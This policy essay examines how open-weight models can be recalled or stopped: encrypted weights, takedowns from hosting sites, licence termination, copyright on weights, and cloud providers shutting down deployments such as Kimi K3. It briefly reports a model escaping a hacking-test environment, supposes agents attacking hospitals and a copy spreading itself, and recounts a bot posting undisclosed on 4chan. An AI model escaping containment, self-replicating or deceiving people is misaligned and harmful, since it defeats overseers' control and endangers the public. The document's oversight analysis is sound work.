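Researchers have published physical attacks on chips of this kind. An intruder on the internet cannot carry them out, but a customer might, because it keeps the machine in its own building, possibly for years. So might a dishonest employee with access to the hardware. A successful attack could expose the decrypted weights, or let a machine pass attestation while running software that the vendor never approved, in which case the server would send it the key.

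Vendors can make this difficult. They can put the machines in sealed cabinets, send their own staff to operate them, as AWS does, and sell only to organisations with a reputation and assets to lose. A bank would risk a great deal by breaking into its supplier's hardware to take a model it can already use.

Still, the risk grows with the number of sites, because one leak is enough to put the weights beyond recall. If each site independently has a probability p of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n sites is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a thousand sites and a one-in-a-thousand probability at each, that chance is about 63%. These figures are invented and real sites differ considerably, but a vendor with a handful of carefully guarded customers clearly faces less risk than one with thousands.

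The vendor also cannot reverse a leak by changing the key. It can encrypt the next model differently, but the unencrypted weights of the old one will run without contacting the key server. For the same reason, the scheme cannot control models that developers have already released openly. An overseer would have to act on the hardware instead, for example by checking cloud customers or the location of chips.

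A developer could publish only encrypted weights from the start and give a key to anyone who asked. People could then run the model on their own machines, and the developer could still disable it by not renewing their keys. Users would depend on the developer for continued access, though, and could not inspect the weights or alter them without permission.

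## The LLaMA leak and the removal of weights from hosting sites

When outsiders began sharing the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, Meta asked websites to delete the files. The weights did not depend on an expiring key that Meta could refuse to renew. Takedowns don't remove copies that people have already saved, so at best they slow the making of new ones.

### From release to leak in a week

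Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved individually, and only for non-commercial work. On 3 March someone put the weights on BitTorrent and posted the link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The same day, someone asked on Meta's GitHub page for the link to be added to LLaMA's official documentation. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) relayed Vice's judgement that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue open AI research.

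Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face, and on 6 March Meta asked the site to remove them, which it did. In response to one complaint, Hugging Face posted a notice titled *Legal issue(s)* through the account osanseviero. The notice said that Meta had alleged copyright infringement and invited Meta and the page's owner to reply publicly. A visitor replied that the notice's link to a related discussion no longer worked.

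On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about llama-dl, a repository (a shared project folder) owned by a programmer known as shawwn, whom The Verge had interviewed about the leak two weeks earlier. The complaint was made under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects websites that act on copyright complaints from liability for what their users post. Other users had made forks of llama-dl, which are copies that GitHub records as descendants of the original. GitHub leaves forks alone unless a complaint explicitly covers them (*A Better DMCA Process*). Meta (2023) claimed that most of these forks also infringed its rights, and GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories the next day.

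In response to one letter, GitHub took down 403 copies of llama-dl. The script did not contain LLaMA's weights but downloaded them from a server elsewhere.

BitTorrent users kept sharing the LLaMA weights. On 10 March, four days after Meta wrote to Hugging Face, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run a compressed LLaMA on a laptop and gave many more people a reason to look for the files. Other users put converted copies back on Hugging Face, where some stayed for years. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for public download under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. It then had little reason to keep trying to get copies of the first version taken down.

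### GPT-4chan, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan by its own decision. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, trained an existing open model, GPT-J, on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for extremism. He let the model post on the board without revealing what it was, and published the weights on 3 June. Within about a week, Hugging Face had restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the argument about the model on its page. People who had saved GPT-4chan shared it by torrent and direct download, and the maker of a popular program for running models at home later told users how to get it.

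Microsoft researchers acted faster, withdrawing the language model WizardLM-2 about a day after they released it on 15 April 2024. They said they had forgotten a toxicity test that the company required before release. Users had already saved the weights and soon put them back on Hugging Face. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had no obvious legal complaint. Commercial hosts also went on selling access to the largest version.

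Runway, which makes video-generation software, published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face in late August 2024, with little explanation. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until users pointed them to a copy at another address, such as one elsewhere on Hugging Face.

A quick removal therefore did no better than a slow one. A day was long enough for people to copy WizardLM-2, and neither Microsoft nor Runway appears to have pursued the copies. Runway's removal caused more disruption than Microsoft's because so much software depended on one address, but users could fix this by changing a line of text.

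### Recognising a copy

A hosting site that wants to keep a deleted model from being uploaded again can record a hash of the file. A hash is a short number computed from the file's contents, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 method. Identical files always have the same hash, whatever their names, and different files practically never do. The site hashes each new upload and rejects it if the hash is on its list.

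Matching files by hash fails as soon as someone changes the file, because altering a single weight gives an unrelated hash. Users often change files for reasons other than evasion. Someone who compresses a model from 16 bits per weight to 4, for example, rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4. It answers nearly as well, but its hash no longer matches. Further training, which adjusts the weights, and merging, which blends two models, also change the hash.

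Some derivatives contain none of the original weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a trainer leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A. The software uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. The trainer can publish B and A alone. That file's hash will never match the original model's, although anyone using the file still needs a copy of the original.

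A site could instead compare the weights, since a lightly trained derivative stays numerically close to its parent. It would have to set a threshold for similarity and convert compressed files to a common form before comparing them. It would also have many files to check. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that Hugging Face was growing by over 100,000 models a month, and found that fewer than 30% of models there name the model they came from.

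BitTorrent distributes files without a hosting site. The person who starts a torrent divides the files into pieces and lists a hash for each piece. A magnet link, a line of text short enough to paste into a chat, contains a hash of that list. A downloader's program uses the link to find other people who have the files, either through a server that keeps track of them or through a directory spread across users' machines. The program fetches pieces from several people at once, checks each piece against its hash, and offers what it has to others. An overseer can get websites to delete the link, but anyone who has saved it can still download the model as long as the people online hold a full set of pieces between them. The download fails if too many of them lose interest and disconnect, so a torrent of an unpopular model may stop working without anyone's intervention.

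### What the sites forbid

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared the policies of seven sites that distribute image-generating models, including Hugging Face and Civitai, which is popular with hobbyists. All seven prohibit or restrict deepfakes of real people, hateful material and infringement of intellectual property. Only four have a rule against depictions of cruelty and abuse. An eighth site, CivArchive, catalogues models from the others, including ones they have deleted, and publishes no content policy or takedown procedure.

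Hugging Face forbids models of identifiable people who have not consented, but it relies heavily on users to report violations. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 200 models that probably broke this rule, and suggested that the site may act only when someone complains. After journalists exposed some of the uploaders, Hugging Face removed some or all of their material but left most of their accounts open, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

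Hosting sites have done better at enforcing rules that are strict and widely supported. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models tuned to produce child sexual abuse images and removing five to ten models a month. *Deepfakes on Demand* found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors.

Hugging Face has been much more tolerant of language models stripped of their safety training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such models published there between January 2024 and March 2026, not counting compressed copies.

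An overseer can also use copyright to get a model deleted, but this is awkward. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that a false complaint can lead to a claim for damages, and advises writing to the user first. A developer whose licence let people redistribute the model has little basis for a complaint, and a government that thinks a model is dangerous does not own the copyright.

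### Where banned models went

Civitai provides the best-documented test of a large removal. In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people, which some users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before deleting their models, and its users spent that time organising an archive on Discord, a chat service. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid them.

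An earlier tightening of Civitai's rules, on 23 April 2025, set off a similar rush. Wang and colleagues studied models whose own descriptions advertise a use that at least one site prohibits or restricts. More of these listings were created in April 2025 than in any other month, and 62% of the April listings were on CivArchive. Most of those CivArchive listings had come from Civitai on a single day, 24 April. The new rules barely affected what people posted on Civitai itself, where new listings of this kind fell from 451 in April to 446 in May.

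Copies can spread without anyone organising an archive, because some sites copy one another's models to enlarge their catalogues. By the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues had found 23,947 listings across the eight sites, of which 9,760 (41%) were mirrors of models first posted elsewhere. CivArchive accounted for 8,318 listings. Civitai had already deleted 997 of those models (about 12%), but all of them were still available through CivArchive.

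Language models spread in much the same way, though people copy them mainly for convenience. Volunteers compress models for the many users who want a smaller file that will run on a home computer. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of the 3,471 models, an average of 2.4 each. About 1,800 of them were copies of one producer's 192 models. The account that made 936 of the compressed copies is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its work persist elsewhere, without saying how many. These figures are approximate because 10a Labs sorted the files with an AI classifier whose accuracy it did not check.

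Derivatives also have derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced connections among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling family trees that varied greatly in size. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% of downloads there go to models at least two steps removed from an original. An overseer who deletes a faulty original therefore leaves behind direct and later derivatives that may have the same fault, and most of them do not list the model they were made from.

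About 95% of the image-model listings in Wang and colleagues' study were LoRA files, which cannot run without a base model. About a fifth still used early versions of Stable Diffusion, the family that includes the model Runway deleted. An overseer could in principle disable thousands of these add-ons by removing a few base models, but those models are among the most widely copied files, which makes them hard to remove.

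### Peng and MacCarthy on banning a model

In the summer of 2026, US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and commentators argued about whether a ban on any open model could work. The AI reporter Tony Peng thought it could not, because people around the world share published weights within minutes. Peng argued that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy (2026) quotes and rejects this argument in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test open models for safety and ban those that fail.

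MacCarthy compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, even though some people break those laws. On this view, a bad actor has to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where it would have little appeal to ordinary companies and users.

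Peng is right that determined people can get the weights. MacCarthy's claim that they would have to go through a hosting site or a cloud is wrong for any model that runs on a private machine. LLaMA reached the public by torrent before it reached Hugging Face, and nobody who downloaded it that way needed a company's permission. The archivists who saved Civitai's models were hobbyists with a few weeks' notice, and a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could presumably do as well. Anthropic agreed with Peng on this point in July 2026, arguing that a ban on use by American businesses would miss the people most likely to do harm. The argument is a little more persuasive coming from Anthropic because such a ban would have hurt its competitors.

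MacCarthy has better evidence on how much use a ban would prevent. GitHub told NTIA in 2024 that most things people post online remain obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people find it. Data from 10a Labs support this. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies it counted, and developers mostly take what is easy to install. Of the 1,643 applications it found that use or recommend such models, 43% mention Ollama, a service that installs a model with one command, while only 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lack of technical skill or of a usable interface can keep people from using a published model, just as a lack of hardware can.

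Even the underground distribution of models depends partly on companies that a court can find. CivArchive mostly stores links, and the files for a quarter of its listings in Wang and colleagues' study were on Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. Only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Two archives on Hugging Face held the same 9,982 files, so a shared list of hashes, which Wang and colleagues recommend, would probably have caught one of the archives. Hashes suit this task better than most because an archivist usually wants to preserve the original file unchanged. Wang and colleagues also found two companies that offered 3,930 of the models as a paid online service requiring no download, and a government could order both to stop.

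A government could also make hosts responsible for what they carry. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability. Civitai changed its rules under commercial pressure as well as new laws, so a government might not need a ban.

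MacCarthy's comparison with child pornography is weaker. Many countries punish people for possessing such images as well as distributing them, and police forces cooperate across borders to find them. A ban that applied only to hosting sites and clouds would have much less force. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers outside the United States are the hard part, and hopes cooperation with China will solve this. Until then, a single uncooperative site such as CivArchive can do a lot of damage.

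None of these studies measured how many people used a model before and after its removal. Wang and colleagues collected download counts, which averaged about 23,000 per model on CivArchive and 1,500 on Civitai. The higher CivArchive average is only weak evidence against MacCarthy, because CivArchive points to files on other sites and the counts combine downloads made before and after a ban. The evidence that inconvenience reduces use is therefore indirect, though it is consistent with how people treat most software.

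Peng and MacCarthy are also partly counting different things. Suppose a thousand hobbyists and ten skilled criminals want a banned model, and the ban deters 90% of the hobbyists and none of the criminals. The number of users falls from 1,010 to 110, as MacCarthy would predict, but all ten criminals still have the model, as Peng would predict. The ban helps a good deal if the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with deepfakes of classmates and colleagues, but it helps little if one competent user is enough to cause the harm, as with a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

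For an overseer trying to stop many misbehaving copies at once, the timing of a takedown matters most. Let f be the share of eventual downloads made before the takedown, and s the share of later ones it prevents. The takedown then prevents a fraction (1 − f)s of all copies. If half the downloads have already happened and the takedown stops four-fifths of the rest, it prevents 40% of the copies, and the other 60% keep running. Developers usually discover a serious fault only after many people have used a model, when f is already high.

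## Revoking the licence to use a model

Taking a model off a hosting site affects only future downloads. A licence also covers the copies that people have already saved, because they need the developer's permission to keep using them. If the developer can withdraw that permission, it has a legal claim against people who continue to use copies on machines it cannot access. Whether it can do so depends largely on the licence it chose at release. It can publish its next model on stricter terms, but it usually can't change the permission it has already given for the last one.

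### When permission ends

Meta's licences for its Llama models are unusually clear about how they end. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), Meta may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaches it, who must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) repeats the clause word for word. Breaking Meta's acceptable use policy or the law counts as a breach. Permission also ends automatically for anyone who sues, claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property.

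The duty to delete covers only "Llama Materials", meaning Meta's own model and documentation and any portion of them. Users own the modifications they make, so a company that has retrained Llama on its own records could argue that it may keep the retrained model. Meta would answer that the retrained model still contains much of the original.

A bigger limitation is that Meta can terminate a user's licence only if that user breaches it. If Meta found a dangerous fault in Llama 4, everyone who had kept to the terms could lawfully carry on using the model.

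Other common licences give the developer even less power to revoke permission. Meta used Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, for a small model it released in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Lawyers generally take this to mean that the developer cannot withdraw it, although a user who ignores the conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices, is not covered.

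DeepSeek has released weights under the MIT licence since its R1 model of January 2025. The licence is a few sentences long and has no termination clause, but it does not include the word "irrevocable" either. A developer might invoke an old common-law rule that someone who gives permission for free may withdraw it. A user who had built a business on the model would argue that it had relied on the permission, and would probably win.

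One early licence came close to providing for a recall. It covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image model that Runway later deleted from Hugging Face, and reserved the licensor's right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that broke its terms. It also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developers had built nothing into the weights that could restrict use remotely.

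### Terms for large commercial users

Some developers now make their biggest users negotiate terms. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, but added a requirement that very large products display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists this licence as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and classes it as permissive. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 a year later and stopped calling the licence a version of MIT.

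Under Moonshot AI's K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt. The licence has no termination clause, does not require users to delete the model, and does not name a court for disputes. Moonshot may not need a termination clause to act against a company over that limit that never signs, because the company never had permission to use K3 commercially. An American appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2008, in a dispute over free software for model railways.

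According to the technology blog Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is above the $20 million threshold, and American companies are signing contracts with Moonshot. Such a contract can give Moonshot much more control over a host than the public licence does, including a right to end the arrangement for reasons other than breach. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot has asked for that right. Some extra conditions are visible in the terms that hosts set for their own customers. The data company Databricks forbids customers from using Kimi on its service to build competing models, a restriction that does not appear in the K3 licence.

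The contracts also make the hosts easier for a government to control. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has argued that downloading open weights might count as receiving information, which some US trade restrictions exempt. But a company that has signed a deal with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it, and sanctions could forbid that.

Meta took a similar approach with a larger model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that companies earning over $20 million a month need a separate licence, and that the terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs. Smaller developers set lower thresholds. Liquid AI's *LFM License* requires a commercial licence above $10 million in revenue, and Stability AI's threshold is $1 million a year, according to ConductAtlas' *Stability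 AI Model License*. Llama's threshold was 700 million monthly users on the day of release, which excluded few companies besides Meta's largest rivals.

Developers wrote these clauses to earn money, and safety seems to have had little to do with it. Still, a developer that has contracts with its largest hosts knows who they are and has some leverage over them.

### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. Non-commercial use was free, and small businesses could pay $20 a month for a licence that capped how many images they made. Within a week, Civitai had temporarily banned the model and everything built on it. The site said that the licence was unclear and might give Stability AI too much power over models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 3 or trained on its images. Stability AI was short of money at the time, and some users feared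 that a future owner would order them to delete their work.

On 5 July Stability AI replaced the licence. The new one made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue under $1 million and removed the cap on images. The company also promised not to ask users to delete images or derived models unless they had broken the law or its rules, even if someone bought the company. Civitai then allowed the model on its site again.

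Civitai banned SD3 because of what Stability AI might do later, although the company had not revoked anyone's licence or threatened to sue. The ban covered more than Stability AI had asked anyone to remove. An unclear licence is a serious risk for a site with investors and assets, but a hobbyist with SD3 on a home computer could safely ignore the dispute, and Civitai's ban did not stop the model from running there.

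However, Civitai gave up very little, because the model was days old and users were already mocking it for drawing deformed human bodies. A company with a popular product built on a model would have more reason to fight, or to interpret the licence in its own favour. Lambert thinks licences have not so far determined which models people adopt, and that many companies will ignore Meta's new terms. Businesses probably respond to a licence when they have an easy alternative and expect someone to enforce it.

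The episode also left Stability AI with less power to revoke licences. Companies that fear deletion demands prefer models whose developers can't make them, so a developer that wants wide adoption has a reason to promise never to demand deletion.

### From notice to injunction

Suppose Meta learns that a marketing firm is using Llama 4 to run thousands of fake accounts, which the acceptable use policy forbids. Meta notifies the firm that the agreement is over. The licence sets no notice period and provides no appeal, so the firm must delete the model and stop using it at once. The licence gives Meta no right to inspect the firm's computers or demand evidence of deletion.

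If the firm denies using Llama, Meta has to prove that it does. This is easy when users follow the licence, which requires them to display "Built with Llama" and to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative's name. Lambert says that almost no one complies with such display rules. Meta could query the firm's system and look for behaviour peculiar to Llama. Chinese researchers did something like this in June 2024, when they showed that a model by three students in the United States had the same rare ability to read characters from ancient bamboo slips as the researchers' own model, and made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model. A firm that expects a lawsuit would be less cooperative, and Meta might get firm evidence only after suing, when a court can order the firm to hand over its records.

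Meta would sue in California, because the licence gives that state's courts exclusive jurisdiction. It could claim breach of contract, copyright infringement or both. Running fake accounts breaks Meta's rules, but it may not infringe copyright in itself. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California held that players of *World of Warcraft* who used a forbidden bot had broken their contract without infringing the game's copyright. Terminating the licence gives Meta a stronger copyright claim. The same court ruled in 1993 that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy of it, so after termination the firm arguably infringes each time it loads Llama.

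Meta can then ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. To get one, Meta would have to show, among other things, that money could not repair the harm, which may be difficult for a company that gives the model away. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks if the case is urgent and looks strong, while a full trial may take years. A firm that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and risks fines, and its managers could go to jail.

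All this deals with only one firm, and Meta would need separate evidence against each of a thousand others. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the new Muse licence. Only Meta can terminate a licence it granted, though a government or a victim of the fake accounts may have other legal claims against the firm.

### Does copyright protect weights?

Copyright matters so much here because, unlike a contract, it binds even people who never agreed to it. A person who got Llama from a torrent never clicked "I Accept". Meta's licence is also written to cover anyone who uses the model, but American courts usually require evidence that a person saw the terms before enforcing them as a contract. Developers of closed models can also rely on trade secret law, but they lose that protection once they publish the weights.

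It is unclear whether copyright protects weights. American law requires a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone did not entitle a telephone company to copyright in its directory of names and numbers. A model's weights are billions of numbers that an automatic process has adjusted to reduce errors. No person chose their values, and the model's engineers could not say what most of them do.

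Developers can reply that people shaped the weights by choosing the training data, the architecture and the training method. But copyright protects what an author expresses, not the methods used, so an engineer who designs an ingenious training run may still not be the author of the resulting numbers. Developers can also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which American law defines broadly as instructions that bring about a certain result in a computer. This argument is stronger for the code that runs the model, which people have traditionally written, than for the weights.

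Whether copyright protects model weights may depend on the country. British law, for example, has long protected some works that a computer generates without a human author. Developers have mostly avoided testing the question in court. When Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint over the LLaMA downloader, GitHub complied, so no court had to decide whether Meta held copyright in the weights. A developer that sues a determined opponent risks a ruling that no copyright supports its licence, and other users would learn of that ruling.

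### Derivatives and foreign courts

Even with a valid copyright, a developer must show that a derivative comes from its model. Most models on Hugging Face do not name their parent, and merging models makes each one's contribution harder to identify. A model trained on another model's outputs is even harder to classify, because it may contain none of the original weights. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked what "derivative works" meant in the Kimi K2 licence and whether its terms would cover someone who only used Kimi to clean the data for a separate model. Meta's Muse terms extend to outputs, but someone who trains on text they found online may never learn which model wrote it.

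Licences are also hard to enforce across borders. A company in another country can ignore a California injunction if it has no staff, customers or assets in the United States. Courts enforce foreign judgments for money more readily than foreign injunctions, so Meta would probably have to bring a new case in the other country, under that country's copyright law. If an American host refused to sign a contract with Moonshot, Moonshot would most likely have to sue in an American court. Neither developer can enforce payment by withholding the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes K3's successor as available for independent deployment, so a host can install it without a contract.

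### Ending permission without stopping the machine

Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes this as a freedom to run advanced models at home. If Meta revoked an owner's licence, the model would still run on those computers exactly as before, because running the weights involves no licence check.

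Terminating a licence does not itself switch the model off. This hardly matters when the user is a bank, because its lawyers would have the model switched off within days. It matters a great deal when the model is misbehaving and must be stopped sooner, or when nobody admits to running it. If an AI agent is working from a server that someone rented with a stolen credit card, Meta can terminate the licence but has nobody to notify.

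## Very large open-weight models on rented computers

If someone rents a server with a stolen card, the company that owns the server can switch it off without finding out who used the card. The largest open-weight models need so much memory that most people who want to run one have to rent machines. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 family is the best current example. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3's successor as the same model with further training.

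An overseer might one day need to stop K3. The US security company Frontier Security found that the model had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

### How much memory K3 needs

The memory a model's weights take up, in bytes, is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so these weights need at least eight H200s. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 GB and fit on four.

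Operators also need working memory for the text the model is reading and writing, so they often use more chips than the minimum. vLLM is a popular free program for running models. Its *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s as a tested setup at 4 bits for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion weights. A model with 27 billion weights takes up only 13.5 GB at 4 bits and can run on a laptop with 24 GB of memory.

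| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Fewest 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 4 | 13.5 GB | 1, or a laptop |
| 1 trillion weights | 4 | 500 GB | 4 |
| 1 trillion weights | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | mostly 4 | 1,561 GB | 12 |

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights at 4 bits, which leaves little room to shrink it in the usual way, by storing the weights in fewer bits. Going down to 2 or 3 bits would save more memory but usually makes a model less accurate.

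K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text. Most of its layers contain 896 blocks of weights called experts, and each of these layers uses 16 of them per fragment. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains that all the experts still have to stay in memory because different fragments need different ones.

K3 is easiest to run on eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Each of these chips has about twice the memory of an H200. Eight of Nvidia's slightly older B200s are not enough. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* gives their combined memory as 1,536 GB, 25 GB less than the weights alone. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips for efficiency, though K3 can run on fewer.

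The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which it priced at $64 an hour in total. A small business or a criminal could afford a full day at that rate, about $1,500. The model was answering prompts eleven minutes after the company started the software.

K3's size would be more of a problem for a copy that tried to spread by itself. Sending 1,561 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes nearly a day and a half, and the copy would then need a large group of unmonitored chips at the other end.

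### Who runs K3 for other people

Within days of the release, many companies were offering K3 or the machines to run it on. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, sold access to K3 through Microsoft's cloud. Google Cloud published instructions for installing K3 on rented machines and left customers to check that they were complying with Moonshot's licence. Umans served the model from the first day without a deal with Moonshot, so even Moonshot may not have a full list of hosts.

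The hosts do not publish how much K3 traffic they handle, so an overseer cannot tell from public data what share of use it could stop by going to the five largest. Two older figures give a rough idea of the wider market. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, found that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure at around the same time.

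Neither figure covers people who run models on their own machines or measures how concentrated the hosting of open models is. Spending on cloud infrastructure also includes a lot of ordinary storage and computing, while specialist companies such as CoreWeave and Hyperstack concentrate on AI chips. Still, small hosts often rent their machines from bigger companies. If Fireworks refused to stop offering K3 to Microsoft's customers, Microsoft could remove the model from its platform. An overseer may therefore be able to reach many small hosts through a few large suppliers.

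### What a cloud company can see

A host that sells access to K3 by the request loads the model itself, so it knows which model is running. It also handles every prompt and answer.

A company that rents out machines knows less. It has the customer's account and payment details and knows how many chips the customer is using, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It can also measure the chips' power use. It does not normally read the customer's prompts or the model's answers, and its contract or the customer's encryption may prevent it from doing so.

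Some services fall between the two. CoreWeave tells customers who want to run K3 on its dedicated service to upload the weights to its storage and choose their chips and software. CoreWeave runs the gateway that checks logins and directs requests to the chips. It could presumably compare the stored files with the ones Moonshot published, unless the customer had encrypted their copy first.

File comparison fails for derivatives, as it does on download sites, and even K3.1 Pro would not match K3. But K3's size is harder to disguise. Few models have about 1,560 GB of weights loaded across a group of chips and answer requests around the clock, so a cloud company could pick out likely cases from memory use and network traffic. This would also catch many derivatives, because further training doesn't change a model's size. It would not show whether someone had removed the safety training or repaired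 the fault that worried the overseer. A customer could also compress K3 to 2 bits per weight, with some loss of quality, and at 700 GB it would look like many other models.

Even a detector that is usually right can flag mostly innocent customers if few of them run the model it is meant to find. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 large AI deployments, 100 of which run K3. Its detector catches 95% of the K3 deployments and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 95 real cases and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged customers are running something else. The company would have to ask them, or inspect their machines, before cutting anyone off. An emergency might justify suspending all 293 at once, but that could cut off customers such as hospitals.

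### Ordering a cloud to stop a model

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls on published weights can still work at the right chokepoints, which are companies or resources that many copies depend on. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but it also says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

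Suppose US officials discover that agents running on K3.1 Pro are breaking into hospital computers, and a law allows the officials to order American clouds to stop running the model. The order has to define what counts as K3.1 Pro, including which derivatives. Hosts that sell access to the model remove it the same afternoon. Companies that rent out machines search their storage for the model's published files, look for deployments of the right size, and tell any customers they find running it to stop. If a customer refuses or does not answer, the company shuts down the customer's machines and blocks the account. It keeps the disks if investigators want them as evidence.

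The people behind the attacks then open an account elsewhere under another name. Cloud companies can make this harder by checking customers' identities before renting out large groups of chips, as banks do before opening accounts. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. The reporting duty would not have covered someone running a model that Moonshot had already trained.

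Criminals can also evade identity checks with stolen documents or a shell company, and a reseller may rent chips from a cloud provider and pass them on to people the provider hasn't checked. But checks by cloud providers do much less damage to open release than checks by developers would. Just Security argues that making developers identify everyone who obtains an open model would destroy the core of open access. If the rule applied to cloud providers instead, a student could still download K3 anonymously and would have to show identification only when renting enough chips to run it.

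The bigger objection is that cloud companies would be inspecting customers' private work for the government. A rule that lets them search for K3 could later be used to search for a political opponent's model. Limiting searches to named models and requiring a court's approval would help, but would also slow the response. Cloud companies could mostly monitor memory, power and network traffic, and open a customer's files only when they have a specific reason.

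### Location checks and remote disabling

Governments could also act through the chips. US lawmakers have mostly pursued this to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced AI chips to include a way to verify where exported chips are.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists building inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as possible ways to track chips. To use signals, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with its built-in key, as it would for attestation, and returns it. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 100t km from the server.

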